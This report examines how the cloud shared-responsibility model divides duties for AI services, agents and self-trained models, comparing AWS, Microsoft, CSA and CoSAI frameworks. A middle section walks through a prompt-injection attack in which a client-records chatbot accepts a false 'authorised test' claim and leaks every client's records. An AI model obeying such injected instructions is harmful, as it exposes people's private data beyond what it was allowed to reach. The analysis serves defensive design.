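# The cloud shared-responsibility model applied to AI model development

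## How cloud computing divides security duties

The shared-responsibility model is the doctrine by which cloud providers divide security work with their customers. The provider secures the infrastructure: the buildings, the hardware and the software that splits one physical machine into many rentable ones. The customer secures whatever it stores and runs on that infrastructure. The best-known version is from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft publishes its own. Providers have since extended the doctrine to AI services, and some customers now train AI models on rented machines. If one of those models turns out to be dangerous, it matters whether the doctrine makes the customer solely responsible or doesn't cover that kind of problem at all.

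### Three ways to rent a computer

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard definitions. It defines cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that a customer can acquire and release quickly, with very little contact with the provider. The provider shares its machines among many customers and meters each customer's use.

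Mell and Grance distinguished three service models by how much of the system the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networking and can run any software on them, including its own choice of operating system. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer supplies an application and the provider runs everything underneath it. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses the provider's finished application, such as web-based email, and controls at most a few settings.

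A cloud provider takes on more of the security work as it controls more of the system. The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes this division in a guidance sheet, *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024). Under IaaS, the provider secures the physical equipment and keeps its customers isolated from one another, while the customer secures the operating system, applications and network rules. Under PaaS, the provider also secures the operating system and platform software, but the customer still has to write secure code and configure the service properly. Under SaaS, the provider also secures the application, and the customer is responsible only for the settings, the access rules and its data.

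In Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, the customer is always responsible for its data, accounts, access management, and endpoints (the laptops and other devices that connect to the service), whatever service it rents. According to the NSA, customers often assume that the provider protects more than it does. Cloud platforms "do what they're told", and nobody at the provider checks whether an instruction was wise. The NSA also says the provider doesn't have to notice when an intruder exploits a customer's mistake.

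### Security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud

AWS's current public statement, the *Shared Responsibility Model*, makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. For a rented virtual machine, the dividing line is just above the virtualisation layer, which lets one physical server run several virtual machines and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own "guest" operating system. AWS looks after the building, the server, the server's "host" operating system and the virtualisation layer. The customer patches the guest system and its applications, and sets the rules of a firewall that AWS supplies.

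That division of duties fits IaaS but is less exact for other kinds of service. *AWS Security Best Practices* (AWS, 2016) divides duties differently for infrastructure services such as virtual machines, managed services such as databases, and "abstracted" services such as file storage, where AWS runs everything up to the point at which the customer stores and retrieves data. Even these three categories may be too few. The blog post *Why hasn't AWS shared responsibility model changed in over 6 years* counts more than 305 AWS services and objects that the customer's duties differ from one to the next. In the post's chart, three items always belong to the provider, five always belong to the customer, and the rest depend on what the customer rents.

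The phrase "shared responsibility" dates from about 2010. Around then, AWS's *Updated: AWS Security Whitepaper* announced a fourth edition of the company's main security paper, which added some discussion of "shared responsibility principles". The edition also listed control objectives under SAS 70, an American auditing standard for companies that run services on behalf of others, which suggests that AWS was writing for readers concerned with audits. A blogger found the term "Shared Responsibility Environment" in an AWS paper of January 2011, and the present name in a talk that Jeff Barr of AWS gave that year.

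A company's auditors check its "controls", meaning measures such as a locked server room or a required approval before anyone changes the software. AWS's *Risk and Compliance* (2015) explains that auditors traditionally walk through the process, examine evidence and observe the control directly. They cannot do this when the servers are in Amazon's data centres, and Schwartz (2012) reported that Amazon did not let customers tour them. SiliconANGLE (2013) described the lack of control and visibility as a deal-breaker in case after case, and wrote that AWS was asking large companies for a "massive leap of faith".

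The doctrine gave auditors a way round this. It let them sort every control by owner and then accept an outside auditor's report for the ones they could not inspect. AWS still sorts controls this way:

- The customer "inherits" physical and environmental controls entirely from AWS.
- Both parties perform patching, configuration and staff training, each on its own side of the line.
- The customer alone handles some matters, such as keeping particular data inside a particular security zone.

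An independent auditor tested whether AWS's controls were well designed and worked in practice. AWS said that customers could use the resulting SOC 1 Type II report, the successor to SAS 70, even in the financial audits that the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires. Barr's *Updated AWS Security White Paper; New Risk and Compliance White Paper* announced the first edition of the compliance paper and mentioned its section on topics that customers raised regularly. One such question, who owns which controls, was still on the list in *AWS Answers to Key Compliance Questions* (AWS, 2023). Microsoft introduced its own paper on shared responsibilities with much the same aim, to show customers where its controls end and theirs begin.

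This solved the buyers' problem, but they had to accept reports from auditors whom the provider had engaged. The NSA notes that customers usually cannot test the underlying infrastructure themselves. AWS told customers about its controls, but it wrote that customers do not tell AWS how they use or configure what they rent, which was attractive to a bank worried about its secrets.

### One database, rented two ways

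A company that keeps its client records in a database can rent a virtual machine from EC2, AWS's basic computing service, and install the database software itself. Or it can rent a ready-made database from Amazon RDS, a managed service. AWS's *What is Amazon Relational Database Service (Amazon RDS)?* compares the two options, and its *Security in Amazon RDS* lists the duties the customer still has with RDS. The following division of duties draws on both documents and the 2016 best-practices paper.

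| Task | Database on a virtual machine (EC2) | Managed database (RDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, cooling and server hardware | AWS | AWS |
| Installing and patching the operating system | Customer | AWS |
| Installing and patching the database software | Customer | AWS |
| Backups | Customer | AWS runs them; the customer fits them to its recovery plan |
| Encrypting stored data | Customer | Customer chooses it; the service carries it out |
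| Firewall rules | Customer | Customer |
| Permissions and database logins | Customer | Customer |

A table like this, which assigns each task or layer of a system to a party, is called a responsibility matrix. If a researcher publishes a serious flaw in the database software, the customer has to install the fix on EC2, while AWS installs it on RDS. If one of the customer's employees opens the firewall to the whole internet and gives the database a weak password, the customer is responsible for the resulting leak on either service. The RDS firewall is closed by default, which is safe, but the customer can change that setting.

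The database also shows that whoever can change a layer has to secure it. AWS sells a variant, RDS Custom for Oracle, that gives the customer full administrative access to the operating system. AWS's *Patching and upgrading* cites that access as the reason responsibility for patching returns to the customer. This division makes sense, since a provider can hardly keep a system patched while someone else is free to change it.

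### A guide to tasks, with no force of its own

AWS does not treat a responsibility matrix, which lists the duties of each party, as a contract. *Introduction to AWS Security Processes* (AWS, 2016) states that it creates no warranties or contractual commitments, and that AWS's agreements with its customers control what AWS owes them. The AWS best-practices paper of the same year carried an identical notice, and in 2023 AWS was still telling readers that its compliance answers neither formed part of any customer agreement nor modified one. If AWS failed to patch a managed database and a thief got in, the customer's claim for compensation would therefore depend on its agreement with AWS, regardless of what the matrix shows.

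The government documents are no stricter. Mell and Grance wrote their definitions for federal agencies, made them optional for everyone else, and did not mean to prescribe a particular way of delivering services. The NSA offers advice and refers customers to the provider's documentation, terms of service and service level agreement to learn how security duties are actually divided for each product.

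The shared-responsibility model is a published guide to who performs which security task, and it is binding only where a contract or a law adopts it. Laws and industry standards can also require particular controls. AWS gave as examples the payment-card industry's data standard and the US federal information security law, both of which require independent proof of compliance. The responsibility matrix helps an auditor find who performs each control, but the obligation comes from the standard or the law.

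The word "responsibility" can mean a duty to perform a task or liability for harm. The responsibility matrix assigns tasks. If it assigns a customer the task of patching a server, it does not follow that the customer alone must compensate everyone harmed because the server was unpatched, or that the provider owes them nothing.

### Security and safety

Security here means protecting the customer's system from attackers, while safety means protecting third parties from that system. The original shared-responsibility model covered only security. AWS described the model's purpose as helping to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its customers' systems and data, and the tasks the model divided, such as patching, encryption and access control, all serve that purpose.

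The shared-responsibility model does not cover harm that a customer does to other people. A customer could rent a virtual machine from AWS, patch it promptly, encrypt its disks, guard its passwords, and use it to run a fake banking site. Both the customer and AWS would have met all their duties under the model, even though people lost their savings to the site. Providers do have rules about misuse. AWS, for instance, mentioned an Acceptable Use Policy in 2015 when it explained which security scans customers could run. But such a policy is separate from the model, serves a different purpose, and does not divide the work of preventing harm between provider and customer.

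The shared-responsibility model protects one group of outsiders, the other customers on the same server. Under IaaS, the provider isolates customers from one another so that an intruder or hostile customer on one virtual machine cannot reach the others. These outsiders are also customers, though, and the threat is still an attack on their systems.

Security and safety also overlap. When criminals steal a hospital's records, the security failure harms its patients. The overlap is larger with AI, because a thief who copies a dangerous model can use it. But even excellent security doesn't make a model harmless when its rightful owner uses it.

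### Training a model on rented machines

In this report, an AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. To train a model, a computer runs it on data, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The whole computation, from data to finished model, is called a training run, and the organisation that conducts it is the model developer. The weights are the valuable product. They fit in ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, and usually costs far less than the original run.

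The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, it takes. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 FLOPs per second without pause for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), would perform roughly 2.6 × 10^24 in total. This number doesn't directly measure what the model can do. A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause severe harm to third parties, such as by giving serious help with a cyberattack. Developers look for such capabilities mainly by testing the model.

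Few organisations own a thousand such chips, and a small developer may need them for only a few weeks. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, explained that a company that rents computing can pay for what it uses and avoid building for a peak in demand, after which the equipment would sit idle. The company also leaves power, networking and hardware failures to the provider. A training run is an extreme case of such a peak. Brackett named Cohere, Stability AI and Character AI among the developers that used Google's specialised AI chips through its cloud. Large firms rent too, and Anthropic, one of the largest developers, ran training on AWS.

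Alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a newer group of providers rents out computing specifically for AI. Brackett listed CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, and observed that these firms did not yet have long records of security and reliability. Brackett also warned that a shortage of AI chips could lead customers to overlook security requirements in the rush to get computing power.

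## How the division was redrawn for AI services

Most companies that use AI pay for access to a model that another company has trained. The customer's software sends the model a prompt, which is text that usually contains instructions and a question, and the model generates a reply. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service all work this way. The provider runs the model on its own machines, so the customer never handles the weights. Such a model is a managed model, much as Amazon RDS is a managed database.

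Suppose a company keeps its client records in a managed database and adds a chatbot that answers clients' questions about their accounts. It builds the chatbot on Bedrock with Anthropic's Claude model. The original doctrine still covers the servers and the database, but it offers little guidance on who is responsible if the chatbot misinforms a client or shows one client's records to another.

### What changes when the service is a model

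The rented database involved two parties, AWS and its customer. The chatbot adds a third, Anthropic, which trained the model but runs neither the cloud service nor the chatbot. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* therefore advises customers who build on someone else's model to check the legal terms of both the cloud service and the model developer. Sometimes one company is both the cloud provider and the model developer, as when Google sells its Gemini models through its own cloud.

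The extra party matters because a fault in a model is hard for anyone else to repair. AWS can patch database software for every customer at once, but there is no real equivalent for a model. According to AWS, the only fully effective way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and train a new version. AWS also warns that a model has no built-in access control over what it learned in training or what the customer later gives it. A customer who discovers such a weakness in a rented model can build defences around it, but these don't remove the weakness.

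A model's replies are also hard to predict. Microsoft observes that the output of a generative AI product depends heavily on what the user types, and less on the product's designers than in ordinary software. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project of the standards body OASIS Open, gives two examples in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), neither of which involved a stolen password or an exploited, unpatched server. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay the customer $812.02. A car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 after a customer manipulated it.

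Providers of managed models screen what goes into the model and what comes out. Microsoft says an AI platform needs a safety system that filters harmful instructions and replies, including hate speech and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. It builds such a system into Azure OpenAI Service and Security Copilot, a finished product for security teams. It also sells a separate filtering service that customers can add to their own applications. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* lists safeguards that include configurable content filters, detection of personal information, and automated checks intended to catch false statements.

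These filters provide some safety as well as security. Stopping a jailbreak may protect the customer's data, while stopping a hateful message protects whoever would have read it, who may have no contract with anyone involved. This extends the old doctrine only to a limited degree, since the customer can adjust at least some of the filters and they come with the managed service. CoSAI expects a customer that runs its own model on rented machines to supply all the guardrails and monitoring itself.

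Whoever runs a model can also watch how people use it. CoSAI assigns output monitoring to the company that serves a model and usage monitoring to the provider of a managed platform. The model developer may also see prompts and outputs. AWS promises on its safeguards page that Bedrock never shares inputs and outputs with model developers, but the analyst firm Securosis described an exception in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, written in June 2026 after Claude Fable and Claude Mythos arrived on the service. Once a customer's account opts in, Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs for the affected models for 30 days. Securosis accepted that the setting was the customer's responsibility, but objected that AWS introduced it without warning and that a single command could switch it on for a whole account. Storing prompts for a month would let a developer look for misuse, but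 would reduce the privacy that had attracted customers to Bedrock.

### From two parties to eight

The first attempts to extend the shared-responsibility model to AI still divided responsibility between two parties. One proposal, *Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), appeared on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. It divided the work between an "AI service provider" and an "AI service user" who builds applications. Under IaaS, the user picks an existing model, trains it further on its own data and hosts the result. Under PaaS, the provider hosts a trained model and secures both the model and its training data. The user secures the application, and the two share control of the prompts. Under SaaS, the provider looks after the model, which the user never sees.

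Parts of Manral's proposal are hard to reconcile with ordinary cloud practice. It made the IaaS user responsible for securing the physical infrastructure, even though the provider supplies it, and made the SaaS user responsible for application security, which the NSA assigns to the SaaS provider. Manral offered the proposal as early terminology and asked for feedback, so it would be unfair to judge the details too strictly. A more lasting problem is that it has no separate role for the model developer, so in the chatbot example AWS and Anthropic would both be "the provider".

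Microsoft also divides the work between an AI provider and a customer, but it splits the AI system into three layers. A Microsoft slide lists the tasks in each:

- The AI platform runs the model. Its tasks are model safety, accountability, tuning, design and the governance of training data.
- The AI application is the software that people use. Its tasks cover plugins, design, infrastructure and safety systems.
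- AI usage is what people do with the application. Its tasks are user training, identity and access, and data security and governance.

Microsoft's general rule is that whoever performs a task secures it, although the provider may let the customer configure some of the controls. Who performs the task depends on what the customer rents. According to a Microsoft e-book, a customer of a finished product such as Copilot manages only the data and how the product is used. A customer who builds on Azure's managed AI services secures the application and its use, and one who runs its own model on rented machines must also secure the model.

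Microsoft advises customers to "configure before customize". It recommends starting with Copilot, moving to Azure OpenAI Service if Copilot can't do the job, and building a custom model only with deep expertise in data science and in the security, privacy and ethics of AI. This is reasonable because a Copilot customer has the fewest things to get wrong, though it also points customers towards Microsoft's own finished products.

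The Cloud Security Alliance later gave the model developer a separate role in its AI Controls Matrix, released in July 2025 with 243 controls in 18 domains (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). An update described in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) raised the number of controls to 247. The matrix has five roles: the cloud provider, the model developer, the application provider, the AI customer, and the "orchestrated service provider", which connects models to other services. *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), in the trade publication Virtualization Review, argued that this role-based structure matters because AI responsibilities span so many layers. The matrix's model security domain has 13 controls, which cover the protection of weights and threats such as prompt injection and unauthorised access to the model.

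The shared-responsibility model was first useful for sorting controls for auditors, and the AI Controls Matrix is closer to that use than the other AI frameworks are. Each control has an ownership entry. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* pointed out that some controls belong to one party and others are shared. A company can assess itself with a 320-question questionnaire, or go further and have an outside auditor certify it.

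Bregkou also compared the matrix with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Of the 247 controls, 50 have a full counterpart in the Act, 112 have a partial one and 85 have none. According to Bregkou, this is because the Act concentrates on matters such as transparency and human oversight and does not prescribe infrastructure security. The comparison counts controls that are missing from the Act but not duties in the Act that are missing from the matrix, so a company could satisfy every control and still break the law.

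CoSAI, whose governing board approved its framework on 26 May 2026, went furthest in adding parties. It started from the existing three-layer models, Microsoft's and Manral's among them, and expanded them to five layers:

- AI business and usage, which includes the rules of regulated industries such as medicine and banking.
- AI information, which covers data and who may use it.
- AI application.
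- AI platform.
- AI model provider, which covers the training data, the development of the model and its supply chain.

Eight kinds of party work across these layers: model developers, cloud providers, data suppliers, companies that run models for others, application developers, companies that supply software for building agents, users, and the people who govern an organisation's use of AI. One company can hold several of these roles.

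### AWS's five scopes

AWS took a different approach and sorted its customers' projects. AWS numbers its five scopes by how much of the model and its data the customer owns:

1. An employee uses a public chatbot, for example to find ideas for a marketing campaign.
2. The company buys a business application with AI features, such as a scheduling tool that drafts agendas.
3. The company builds its own application on another developer's model. The client-records chatbot belongs here.
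4. The company fine-tunes another developer's model, perhaps to summarise patient records.
5. The company trains a model from scratch.

For each scope, AWS gives advice on governance, legal matters, risk, controls and resilience. An employee using a scope 1 service should mostly use public data, since the service may reuse whatever it receives. In scope 2, the company should look for contractual protection and a way to opt out of having its data used for training. From scope 3 up, the company should work out how an attacker might abuse its system, including by manipulating the model.

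Nearly all of this is advice to the customer, and no column lists what AWS does. CoSAI's framework says that AWS had published no AI shared-responsibility model by the time the framework came out. On a narrow reading this was right, because customers can use the scopes to work out their own duties but not AWS's. AWS had, however, applied the general shared-responsibility model to its AI services. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* uses the usual split between security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. In *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS takes responsibility for responding to incidents in the Bedrock service itself and leaves customers to deal with incidents on their own side.

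Responsibility for the model's behaviour remains unclear. If Bedrock is working normally and Claude gives a harmful answer, AWS could argue that no incident has occurred in the service. The customer could reply that it neither trained the model nor runs it. The distinction between security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud doesn't resolve this, but AWS would at least have to take a position if it published a table with a row for model behaviour.

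CoSAI's remark is a little surprising, because AWS had named CoSAI in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* as one of the organisations that refer to its scopes, and one reviewer of CoSAI's framework had an Amazon email address. CoSAI's reference list includes Microsoft's models and Manral's proposal but nothing from AWS.

| Framework | How it divides the work | Parties with duties | Separate role for the model developer? |
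|---|---|---|---|
| Manral | IaaS, PaaS and SaaS | Two | No |
| Microsoft | Three layers, each under IaaS, PaaS and SaaS | Two | No |
| AWS scopes | Five scopes, by the customer's ownership of the model | Mainly the customer | Only as a source of legal terms |
| AI Controls Matrix v1.1 (Bregkou) | 247 controls in 18 domains | Five | Yes |
| CoSAI | Five layers, each under four kinds of service | Eight | Yes |

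### Software that acts by itself

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to take actions, such as sending an email or changing a record. Agents make responsibility harder to divide, because the customer may not have approved the particular action that caused harm.

AWS published a second set of scopes, for agents, in November 2025. It separates agency, meaning what an agent has permission to do, from autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person's approval. AWS explains the four scopes with a calendar assistant. In the first scope, the assistant finds times when two colleagues are free, and a person books the meeting. In the second, it proposes a time and asks before it sends the invitation. In the third, a person requests a meeting and the assistant books it without asking again. In the fourth, it reads the summary of an earlier meeting, sees that six people agreed to meet on Friday,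 and books the session although nobody asked it to. AWS again directs its advice to the customer, recommending stronger controls at each step.

CoSAI defines six levels of autonomy for AI agents, adapted from a standard for self-driving cars, and accountability changes as the level rises. When a person starts every action, the user or the user's organisation is accountable. When the agent works under approval or supervision, accountability shifts to the application developer. At the top two levels, the application developer shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform, though the user's organisation must still set the agent's limits.

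Microsoft has an "AI agent shared responsibility model", which it lists as a companion to the general AI version. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, described how responsibility is divided for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. Microsoft supplies the tools for observing agents, enforcing policies and keeping audit records. The customer configures those tools, decides what agents may do, and is responsible for the outcomes of actions "taken under human authority". SoftwareOne found this division reasonable but told customers not to treat it as settled.

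CoSAI and Microsoft seem to disagree. Vendors become more accountable under CoSAI's scheme as agents become more independent, whereas the customer remains responsible for outcomes in SoftwareOne's account of Microsoft's approach. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, depending on what "human authority" covers. Someone who switches on a calendar assistant has authorised it in a general sense, but not the mistaken invitation it sends a month later.

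### A chatbot that leaks client records

CoSAI tests its framework on a prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a model will read. The attack works because the model receives the application's instructions, any documents the application has fetched, and the user's message all as text, and cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. In CoSAI's example, an attacker gets past a customer-facing chatbot's guardrails and obtains personal information from a connected database.

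In the client-records chatbot, the attack might go as follows. The application instructs Claude to discuss only the logged-in client's account. The attacker logs in, claims to be running an authorised test, and asks for the details of every client in a certain town. Claude accepts the claim and requests the records. The application passes the request to the database using its own login, which can read the whole table. The database returns the records, and Claude includes them in its reply.

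CoSAI divides accountability for such a leak among four parties:

- The model developer, here Anthropic, is accountable for how easily the model falls for prompt injection. It must also document known weaknesses in the model card, a published description of what the model can and cannot do.
- The cloud provider, here AWS, is accountable for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers isolated so that the damage doesn't spread.
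- The application developer is accountable for checking inputs, adding guardrails, and restricting access to data so that the chatbot could not have reached the records.
- The company that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding which of it the chatbot may read, and having a plan for incidents.

If the company wrote the chatbot itself, it is also the application developer and has both sets of duties.

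The four duties would have helped to very different degrees. Isolation between customers would not have stopped this leak, because the attacker never left the company's own system. A more resistant model would have made the attack less likely to succeed. The most dependable defence was in the application. AWS recommends checking permissions and filtering data before anything reaches the model. If the application had let the database return only the logged-in client's records, the attacker would have received only their own details, however easily the model could be manipulated.

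Microsoft's public guidance puts more of this on the customer. On its general shared-responsibility page, Microsoft takes responsibility for the AI infrastructure, model hosting and platform safeguards. It makes customers accountable for how they apply AI, which includes "mitigating prompt injection risks". On its AI page, described above, Microsoft also expects the platform's safety system to deal with jailbreaks. The two pages are compatible if Microsoft filters what it can and the customer handles whatever gets through. But on that reading, only the customer is accountable for a model that is unusually vulnerable to these attacks.

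CoSAI assigns that weakness to the model developer, which is an improvement, but the duty is fairly light in practice. The main evidence CoSAI wants from the developer is documents, such as model cards and adversarial testing reports. It sets no minimum level of resistance, so a developer could truthfully report that its model obeys one injected instruction in ten and still have supplied the evidence.

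Who owns the input also depends on the route of the attack. CoSAI has a separate table for types of prompt, which makes the customer accountable for what users type on a managed platform. But an attacker could cause the same leak by hiding the instruction in a document that the chatbot later fetches, such as a complaint letter in a client's file. CoSAI marks fetched documents on a managed platform as "shared".

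### One accountable party for each component

CoSAI's central principle is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party. The idea comes from RACI charts, a management tool that distinguishes the person who does a task (responsible) from the person who answers for it (accountable) and the people they consult or inform. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* used the same tool to define security roles in 2024.

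When every control has a named owner, a company can fix problems faster because it knows whom to call. Without named owners, CoSAI expects the model developer to blame the customer's configuration, the cloud provider to blame the customer, and the application team to blame the model's limits. Named owners also let the company ask for evidence of testing before it signs a contract, instead of finding out during an incident that nobody had been testing a filter.

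The rule that each component has a single owner is less useful when a harm has several causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model follows one injected instruction in 50 and the platform's filter misses one in ten. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 500 gets past both, and 10,000 attempts produce about 20 leaks from an application with no access limits of its own. Real attackers would succeed more often because they would look for wording that defeats both defences. Each owner might consider its own failure rate acceptable, but the rule makes no one accountable for the combined rate.

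The deploying company is only partly responsible for the combined rate, although CoSAI could argue that it is fully responsible because its governance staff decide how much risk is acceptable and keep a register of risks. The company chose to connect the chatbot to real client records. But it can estimate the model's failure rate only by testing or by trusting the developer's figures, and it cannot retrain the model. CoSAI lists limited visibility into a model's behaviour as a risk for customers who buy finished AI products.

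The principle also doesn't establish how much each party contributed. If three of the four parties in the chatbot example failed, CoSAI's method assigns each of the three a repair, which is what an engineer needs. But a client whose address has leaked wants to know who must pay, and whether the application developer's larger mistake excuses the model developer's smaller one.

CoSAI doesn't apply the principle consistently either. Apart from the fetched documents and the most autonomous agents, its table of evidence lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. Its summary table has a more basic problem. Under IaaS, it marks all five layers as "customer-owned" for the customer and "provider-managed" for the provider. By CoSAI's own definitions, this makes the customer fully accountable for layers that the provider owns and operates. More detailed tables in the appendix divide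 responsibility more clearly, so this may be a drafting error in a first version. The entries with two accountable parties look more deliberate and suggest that some parts of an AI system have no natural single owner. The AI Controls Matrix allows for this by letting parties share a control, though sharing again raises the question of who should act first.

### What CoSAI leaves out

CoSAI states that its framework "does not define consequences for accountability failures". It leaves enforcement, liability and the duty to remedy failures to regulation, contracts and company policies, and it tells organisations to make sure their vendor contracts cover these points. "Accountable" in a CoSAI table therefore has no more legal force than "responsible" in AWS's original model.

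Several of the companies involved in the CoSAI framework sell models or cloud services, so they were helping to define their own duties. The contributors included people from Cisco, Intel and Meta, and the reviewers included people from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell. The co-chairs of the technical steering committee came from Anthropic and IBM. The framework carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of every CoSAI member. It is still fairly good evidence of how large technology companies will agree to divide responsibilities, but weaker evidence of what they should owe to people outside the industry.

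CoSAI also places safety outside its scope, along with fairness, privacy, misinformation and several other subjects. The exclusions specifically include the generation of malware and phishing messages, so the framework covers an attacker who tricks a chatbot into revealing client records but not a model that writes the attacker's malware on request. The framework still contains some safety tasks. It makes the model developer accountable for a model's "safety and security systems" and gives the cloud provider a supporting role. Under the framework, model developers should also document what their models can do.

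## Who is responsible for what when a customer trains its own model

A company that trains a model from scratch on rented machines is both the model developer and the customer, and it often writes the application too. The frameworks therefore make it responsible for nearly everything above the hardware. If the model gives a harmful answer, the company has no separate model developer to share the blame with, whereas the company with the client-records chatbot could share it with Anthropic.

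### What the customer takes on

AWS classes a model that a customer trains itself as Scope 5 and tells the customer, "You own every aspect of the model." In *Securing generative AI*, a blog post about the controls that each scope needs, AWS writes that Scope 5 customers are "taking on all the security responsibilities that apply to the model provider" in the other scopes. They choose, collect and clean the training data, build the safeguards, and meet any legal duties that a model developer has. AWS writes of content filters that "now those controls are your job if you need them", so the customer also decides whether the model needs any.

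AWS included Scope 5 for completeness and expected few organisations to train large generative models from scratch. Its example of Scope 5 is a company that builds a model for slow-motion video and licenses it to media firms. Such a model is unlikely to hurt anyone, which may be why AWS's advice focuses on protecting the model and its data.

CoSAI is more explicit about safety. Its IaaS specification makes the customer "Accountable for all AI-specific security and safety", with "Full accountability for training data governance and model behavior". The provider manages the physical infrastructure, networking and storage.

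Microsoft is the only one of the three to say who should train custom models. It advises leaving them to organisations "with deep expertise", but doesn't present this as a condition for renting machines. None of the built-in safety systems that Microsoft names is for rented machines.

CoSAI's summary table has contradictory labels for IaaS and is a poor guide here. Its key defines "customer-owned" to mean that the provider offers no default controls, but the appendix makes the provider responsible for isolating customers from one another, controlling administrative access to the infrastructure, and keeping the platform compliant with standards. The appendix is probably more reliable because it is closer to how clouds work.

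Even CoSAI's appendix fits a self-trained model awkwardly. For the model layer under IaaS, it assigns the customer "Model procurement, licensing, deployment, safety" and lists the provider's responsibility as "Varies by model source". That wording suits a customer who downloads a published model. A customer who trains one has to combine it with the appendix's separate list of duties for model developers. That list includes securing the training infrastructure, which CoSAI also expects of the platform provider. On rented machines, the customer and provider presumably divide this duty just above the virtualisation layer, as in the original shared-responsibility doctrine.

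### One training run from start to finish

A hypothetical start-up of 20 people is training a model to find and fix flaws in software. The same skill would help someone exploit those flaws, so the model could have a dangerous capability. The start-up rents virtual machines with 1,000 AI chips for 30 days, enough for about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOPs if the chips never pause.

The table shows how the AWS, CoSAI and Microsoft frameworks divide the work at each step. It also includes a task that none of them lists.

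| Step | Provider | Start-up | Unlisted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving chips | Supplies the machines | Decides how many it needs | Deciding whether anyone should train this model |
| Loading data | Supplies storage and keeps other customers out | Chooses, licenses and cleans the data | Removing data because it teaches a dangerous skill |
| Training | Keeps the hardware and network running | Runs its code and saves its progress | Testing the half-trained model and stopping if necessary |
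| Storing weights | Supplies storage and encryption tools | Encrypts the weights and sets permissions | Matching the security to what the model can do |
| Testing | Supplies the machines | Tests resistance to attack and documents capabilities | Measuring how much the model would help an attacker |
| Release | Runs the machines, if the start-up serves the model from them | Writes terms of use, adds filters and monitors use | Deciding whether release is safe for outsiders |

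**Reserving chips.** Providers already choose between customers when chips are scarce. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, quotes a 2023 internal document in which a large provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in bursts but couldn't commit to long deals. Choosing between customers is a commercial decision, and none of the three frameworks requires the provider to consider what the customer plans to train.

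Two CoSAI entries come close to addressing this question. One expects an organisation's governance staff to set acceptable levels of risk, but those staff would work for the start-up. The other, in a sample table of human interventions, is an emergency shutdown for "existential risk". This shutdown is for AI agents already in operation, and the organisation's own security chief or another executive would order it.

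For its training data, the start-up collects public code, reports of past flaws, and working attack programs that researchers have published. AWS tells Scope 5 customers to remove "biased or objectionable content" and to avoid personal data. CoSAI wants the developer to check sources and licences, test for bias, and record how the dataset changed from its raw form to the final model. The attack programs, which are some of the start-up's most useful data, could pass all these checks unless somebody at the start-up judged them objectionable.

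**Training.** AWS advises customers to save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so that a run can resume after a failure. The start-up could also test these checkpoints, since they are working models. If one from day 15 was very good at breaking into networks, the start-up could stop training or tighten its security before continuing. None of the three frameworks uses checkpoints this way.

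**Storing weights.** The frameworks cover this step best, because the original doctrine was meant to protect valuable files. AWS tells the customer to encrypt the trained weights and restrict who can read or run them. Its advice on how strict to be is less helpful, because it bases a model's classification on the most sensitive data used to train it. That would keep a model trained on medical records away from most employees. But the start-up used only public data, so its model would get the lowest classification even if it could break into a bank's computer systems.

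**Testing.** CoSAI says a model developer should test its model against "known attack vectors", which shows how easily other people could manipulate the model. The developer should also carry out a "capability assessment", meaning thorough documentation of what the model can and can't do. This assessment is the closest entry to a dangerous-capability test, but CoSAI doesn't name any capability to look for or any result that should delay release. The start-up could meet this duty by writing "finds previously unknown flaws in common software" on its model card.

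AWS took the 20 controls in its table from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. None of them is a test for dangerous capabilities. AWS tells customers in Scopes 3 to 5 to consider "AI safety" when they work out what could go wrong, but it emphasises the threat of prompt injection.

If the start-up sells access to the model and keeps the weights, AWS expects it to write its own terms of use and monitor for violations. AWS adds that the start-up "might need" to analyse prompts and replies to detect abuse. The start-up would have to find its own reviewers for this, whereas AWS may do some of the work when it runs a model itself. For example, IT Brief Australia reported that Amazon staff can review prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, for safety purposes, for up to 30 days.

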